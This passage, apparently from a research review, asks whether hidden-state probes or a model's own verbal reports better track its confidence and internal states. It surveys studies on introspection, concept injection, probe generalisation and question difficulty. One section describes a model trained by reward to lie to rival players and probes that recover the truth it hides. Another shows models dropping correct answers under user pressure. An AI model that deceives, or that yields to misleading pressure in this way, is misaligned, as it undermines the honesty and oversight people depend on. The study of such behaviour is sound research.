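Two quantities that both drift during a conversation can seem related when they aren't, so Martorell and Bianchi also adjusted for the average change from turn to turn. After this adjustment, only wellbeing showed a consistent link between rating and probe, and the link was weak (0.05 to 0.18 standard deviations). They conclude that the ratings are not informative about the model's state before the question.

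That conclusion depends on the probes being accurate. The researchers checked that the probes could separate conversations in which they had instructed the model to be at opposite extremes of a state. A probe might pass this test by detecting the style that the instruction produces, yet still measure the state poorly in ordinary conversations. Random error in a probe would only weaken a real link between the probe and the rating. For the two to move in opposite directions, the probe would need a systematic error, such as responding to the length of the conversation.

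Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a directly measurable quantity rather than probes to test 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. For grammar, a researcher can ask the model which of two sentences is more acceptable and also compute the probability it assigns to each.

Agreement between a model's answers and its probabilities isn't enough to show introspection. Any two models that have learned English will prefer many of the same sentences, so one model's answers will also agree with the other's probabilities. Song and Mahowald therefore tested whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, and found no evidence of this.

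*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that this conclusion rests on null results. The test is also hard to pass. If a model's answers are a noisy copy of its own probabilities, with a correlation of 0.60, and those probabilities correlate with a similar model's at 0.95, the answers would correlate with the similar model's probabilities at 0.57. A difference of 0.03 is easy to miss. Still, the test would be useful in studies of confidence, because a report that predicts a similar model's success rate as well as the reporting model's own may reflect only how hard the question looks.

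In concept injection, experimenters set the model's internal state themselves, so they can check its report without a probe. They add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the hidden states and ask whether the model notices anything. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best at such tasks, though their awareness was limited. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they asked a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%. The signal was strong in later layers but faded in the last two or three. The same document lowered accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B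 from 75.2% to 37.9%, so a prompt that helps one model can make another less accurate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a similar gain without a new prompt. Suppressing a direction linked to refusals raised Gemma 3 27B's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. Default replies can therefore greatly understate what a network detects, at least for artificial disturbances.

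### How much better asking could remove

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much of the added margin comes from format. In the earlier invented example, the probe's error had a standard deviation of 10 points and the report's had one of 20, which made the added margin 16.5 points. We assume that one point of stated confidence corresponds to one point of success rate, and that the parts of the report's error are independent.

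| Error from sampling | Error from wording | Report's error without both | Added margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 points | 3.8 points | 19.5 points | 15.7 points |
| 12.7 points | 8.7 points | 12.8 points | 4.6 points |

The top row uses the smallest estimate of each error and the bottom row uses the largest, so format could account for almost none of the added margin or for most of it. The bottom row is probably too optimistic, because it combines the worst figures from different models and assumes that averaging removes both errors completely.

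Averaging can't remove an error that every reply and every wording share. Asking after the model answers, instead of before, improves both the probe and the report. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, the models didn't sample their replies, so chance in the replies didn't cause the gap of about 0.1 in AUROC between the probe and the report. Rounding and wording may explain some of that gap, but undoing the rounding gained only 0.009.

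## Whether the probe's advantage comes from the model's state or from the probe's training

Researchers fit a probe to thousands of graded answers, but they usually ask the model for its confidence without showing it any grades. Without that feedback, the model may be worse than the probe at turning the same information into percentages. If the probe's advantage comes from its training, a wider margin for the verbal report doesn't show that information gets lost between the hidden state and the report.

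### Giving the report the same grades

A fair test would treat the two readings alike:

1. The researchers grade several thousand answers and split them by topic, so that no topic appears in both the training and the test questions.
2. They fit the probe to the training answers.
3. They use the same grades to recalibrate the model's stated confidence and, separately, to fine-tune the model to state its confidence better.
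4. They train simple classifiers on the words of the question and the length of the answer, with no access to the hidden states.
5. They compare everything on the held-out topics, at equal distances from the boundary.

No published study does all of this, but several do part of it.

Platt scaling recalibrates the model's self-report by fitting only two parameters to the grades, while a linear probe on Qwen3-14B fits 5,121. Even so, recalibration can remove most of a probe's lead in calibration over signals from the model's output, as it did in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*.

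The probe's lead in ranking is harder to attribute to its training. Xi and colleagues fitted their probe only to graded TriviaQA answers and tested it on other sets of factual questions. On EntityQuestions its AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.812 for Qwen3-14B's stated confidence, and on NQ-open the figures were 0.826 and 0.705. Rescaling the stated confidence wouldn't close these gaps.

Fine-tuning can reduce or reverse the probe's advantage. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuned queries beat probes on two of three datasets, and Cacioli's fine-tuned reports recovered nearly all of the probes' discrimination in models with up to 32 billion parameters. But the result depends on the details of the training. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the preregistered training procedure failed, and Gemma 3 4B learned to state a useful confidence only after the researchers later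 dropped a filter on the training data.

Much of the gap, then, probably exists because nobody has trained the model to report its confidence. A user who asks an untrained model for its confidence still needs the wider margin. But if the cause is a lack of training, we should not treat that margin as a fixed loss of accuracy from putting an internal state into words.

### What a model learns from the grades

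Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026, *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, and tested them on held-out topics. The models' stated confidence before training was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (0.04), while the trained estimate had a correlation of 0.73. That estimate came from a linear readout, fitted together with extra weights in the model, instead of the model's words, so the improvement combines the effects of training and a different format.

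The researchers also compared the estimates with the model's consistency, which they defined as

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities that the model assigns to them. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one, right or wrong.

On held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained estimate correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On held-out kinds of arithmetic, which were much closer to the training questions, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The models seem to have learned to predict their errors only near the training data, and further away they mostly estimated how consistently they would answer.

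If a model picks the same wrong option every time, its consistency is 1, but its success rate is 0%, as far below the boundary as possible. The trained estimates were far too high on many such questions. Widening the margin for error doesn't help with these errors, because they aren't near the boundary.

### How much the question gives away

A probe can also score well by recognising hard questions. Bulut splits AUROC into two parts:

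AUROC = λ × W + (1 − λ) × B

W is the AUROC for pairs of attempts at the same question, B is the AUROC for pairs of attempts at different questions, and λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. Most studies grade one answer per question, which makes λ zero, so their AUROC doesn't measure whether the probe can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same question.

A predictor can score well using problem difficulty alone. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was correct, using the model's other answers to the same problem. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other answer. The method used neither the question nor the model's hidden states, yet its AUROC was 0.873.

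When Xi and colleagues compared answers to the same question, their probe's AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for the smaller Ministral-3-8B, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. The probe mostly shows which questions a model can answer, and that is enough to estimate a success rate.

It would be a bigger problem if the probe read only what anyone could see in the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tests this by comparing probes that read the hidden state just before the answer with classifiers that use only features of the question, such as its words and length. Half the answers in each test were right, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the probe's lead over the best question-only classifier in percentage points.

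| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |

For the Qwen model, most of what the probe predicts can be predicted from the question alone. For Llama, the hidden state adds a lot. Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model but had a lead of only 5.8 points on PopQA, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei suggests that the cause is a stage in Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it would confidently get wrong. Llama's lead was still 20.8 and 17.7 points after Kazei removed the refusals, so the probe is detecting more than upcoming refusals.

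### Two answers to one question

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applies both controls to looped models, which run the same layers several times. The hidden states 48 tokens into the reasoning added 0.153 to the AUROC of the token probabilities. When the baseline also included features of the question, the hidden states added only about 0.05. The first figure therefore clearly overstated the gain from reading the hidden states. We can't conclude that two thirds of the probe's information was about difficulty, because the question features and the hidden states overlap, and the study makes no claim about the share.

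The study then compared pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, to rule out any effect of question difficulty. The probe picked the right answer in 71% of 237 pairs. A classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens picked it in 76%. The hidden states therefore contain some information about the particular attempt, but an observer could get at least as much from the text the model had already written.

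In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), an even simpler method, a rule based on length, located failures better than either of two probes in all 20 runs. One of the probes had trained on about two thirds of the test cases, which should have helped it.

### Reports can follow the question too

A model's report may rely on the same clues. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. In one, Llama-3.1-8B read short descriptions of everyday actions, each labelled according to the model's hidden state for that text. After enough examples, the model could predict the label for a new description, which looked like introspection.

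Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the token vectors before the first layer, where the model has done no processing. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The researchers also made labels from a probe fitted to randomly shuffled grades. These labels still depend on the hidden state but are unrelated to the text's meaning. The model's accuracy on them dropped almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

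Their other target was the detection of injected concepts. They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with something. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection here too. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt and a manipulated internal state, they failed to tell the two apart. The models may be detecting that something is odd, but not where the oddity comes from.

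None of these experiments had the model state its confidence in an answer. But if stated confidence depends on how obscure the question looks, then the model's report and the probe's output would both be estimates based on the question, and the report would not be a noisy copy of a private signal. The probe would have the advantage of training on thousands of graded examples.

### Probes on another model's hidden states

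*Masked by Consensus* (2026) divides the information in a hidden state into a public part, which any model could get from the question, and a private part, such as whether this model recalled the fact. It tests for private information by giving the same question to two models. One probe reads the first model's hidden states and another reads the second's, and both predict whether the first model's answer is right.

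Equal overall scores wouldn't rule out private information. Suppose two models, A and B, are both right or both wrong on 85% of questions, and a probe on B predicts B's correctness perfectly but has no information specific to A. Its predictions would match A's correctness on 85% of questions. A probe on A that is right on 85% of every kind of question would have the same overall score. But on the questions where only one model is right, the probe on A would still score 85%, while the probe on B would score zero. Those questions therefore need to be scored separately.

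Overall scores from related work show that much of the useful signal is public. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applied probes to text by five models. A probe's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's. These probes predict whether a claim is true, which depends less on the model that made the claim than a success rate does.

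Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked four models to write a sentence and say whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models did no better than chance, and no better than other models that read the same sentence. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always said the temperature was high, whatever it really was.

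This distinction may not matter to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. An insurer can set a sensible premium from a driver's age and accident record without knowing what goes on in the driver's head. Similarly, a probe that is right 95% of the time at 15 points from the boundary is useful even if it only measures how obscure the question is. Public information such as obscurity is in some ways better, because a user of a closed model can run the question through an open model and probe that instead.

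If a probe on a different model did just as well, the difference between the probe's margin and the report's would show only that the reporting model makes poor use of information available to everyone. We couldn't then describe that difference as error added to the model's internal state.

### Labels that agree on every training example

The observer needs to know what a probe's information is about, whether that information is public or private. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) shows how a perfect score in training can leave this undecided.

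In the experiment, the prompt gives a model a secret number, either 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite number to a rival. With an ally, the true number and the expected answer are always the same, so if a researcher fits a probe only to conversations with allies, the data can't determine which of the two the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

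With a rival, the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's two AUROCs must add up to one:

AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it lied to rivals every time. The ally-only probe at the final layer then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, meaning it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Widening the margin doesn't help with such a probe, because its most confident classifications are as wrong as the others.

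A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the model had neither erased nor hidden the truth, despite the score of 0.006. This probe had about twice as many training examples, including correctly labelled conversations with rivals, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The probe could also be reading a copy of the number, since the prompt states it. In another version, an instructed Gemma model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. There the probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which a simple copy wouldn't explain.

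Checking the probe on more conversations with allies doesn't reveal the problem. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were 100% accurate with allies, but with rivals one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Probes for correctness probably have a milder form of this ambiguity. Right answers tend to be about well-known subjects, and the model tends to stick to them. A probe trained on ordinary graded answers could track any of these three properties, and its mistakes become visible only on answers that have some of the properties but not others.

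### A probe that follows the answer the model keeps

The probe's readings and the model's self-reports diverge when a user replies to the model's answer. In *Not One Belief*, models answered trivia questions and then received one of several follow-up messages. The probe stayed fixed after the first answers.

In 81 cases, Qwen2.5-7B gave a wrong first answer and was wrong again when the user asked it to answer a second time. It repeated its first answer in 67 of these cases and gave a different wrong answer in the other 14. The probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by 0.38 on average, even though both answers were wrong. The estimate rose by 0.64 when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the user persuaded the model to abandon a correct answer. These results fit a probe that tracks how settled the current answer is rather than whether it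 is true.

A misleading message from the user could even reverse the ranking of the readings. The table shows each reading's AUROC on 195 questions before and after the user challenged the model's answer and suggested a wrong one.

| Reading | First answer | After the misleading message |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| True-or-false question | 0.852 | 0.862 |

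Stated confidence started barely better than chance and ended ahead of the probe, so an added margin measured on first answers would be in the wrong direction here. Stated confidence was still badly calibrated, about 0.3 below the model's accuracy, so a user would have to move the cut-off before relying on it.

The finding about persistence doesn't hold for every model. On questions the probe had trained on, its estimate for answers that stayed wrong rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. On held-out questions, the effect remained in Qwen2.5-7B (0.32) and Llama-3-8B, but not reliably in the other four models in the study. Overfitting probably inflated the first result. A probe that has memorized its training questions gives very low scores to the wrong answers among them, so almost any change in the hidden state raises those scores.

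### Taking a probe to new questions

Held-out questions from the same dataset are an easier test for a probe than questions from a new dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that linear probes and more elaborate detectors both performed close to random outside their training data. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also found that neither a linear probe nor the paper's extension of one transferred robustly across three question sets.

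*TriLens* (2026) reports better results. It trained three kinds of probe on each of four benchmarks and tested them on the other three. The average AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.678 for SAPLMA, an older method, and from 0.907 to 0.848 for the paper's own method. Using the earlier conversion, SAPLMA's d′ shrinks by a factor of 1.66, which is close to the factor of 1.61 we lost in the worked example by replacing a probe with a verbal report.

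Transfer depends on the model and the task as well as on the probe. In Kazei's tests, probes on Llama 3.2 3B beat always guessing the most common verdict by 18.9 percentage points on their own dataset and by 15.2 on others. On new datasets, probes on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B did worse on average than that baseline. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests probes that read the hidden states of an observer model instead of the model that wrote the text. It reports AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on new question-answering data but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries.

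Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, give the most useful comparison here because they include verbal reports. They trained a probe on Qwen3 8B's answers to questions in French and applied it to other languages. They also trained probes in each target language. The table shows AUROCs on two question sets.

| Questions | Probe trained in the same language | Probe trained in French | Verbal report |
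|---|---|---|---|
| MKQA, Spanish | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| MKQA, Russian | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| MKQA, Japanese | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Global-MMLU, Spanish | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Global-MMLU, Russian | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Global-MMLU, Japanese | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The probe beats the report in every row when it is trained on graded examples in the test language, but keeps a clear lead in just two of the six rows when trained only on French examples. Much of its lead on Global-MMLU therefore depends on having graded examples in the language being tested. The probe trained on French was still much better calibrated than the reports, even in Japanese, where its ECE on MKQA was 0.16, compared with 0.72 for the reports.

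Discrimination fell roughly in step with increasing distance between the languages. Calibration depended more on how similar the model's accuracy was in the two languages. This makes sense because a probe learns how often the model is right in the training data, so its probabilities will be off if that frequency changes.

Both effects change the margin. The probe in the earlier invented example had a margin of 16.5 points. Suppose half of the probe's response to the success rate comes from a clue that works only for trivia, such as how famous the subject is. On chemistry questions, its reading then moves only half as far for the same change in success rate. Its error stays the same size, so the margin doubles to 33 points, which matches the report's margin in that example after we moved its cut-off. The added margin would be zero if the report did equally well on chemistry.

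If the model is also less accurate in chemistry, the probe's readings may be too high there. A reading that is 5 points too high now corresponds to 10 points of success rate, so the margin becomes 43 points below the boundary and 23 above it. A researcher could correct the cut-off with a few graded chemistry answers, but restoring the original margin of 16.5 points would mean finding a signal that works for chemistry and refitting the probe. The verbal report's margin can also change between topics, so a researcher has to measure both margins again.
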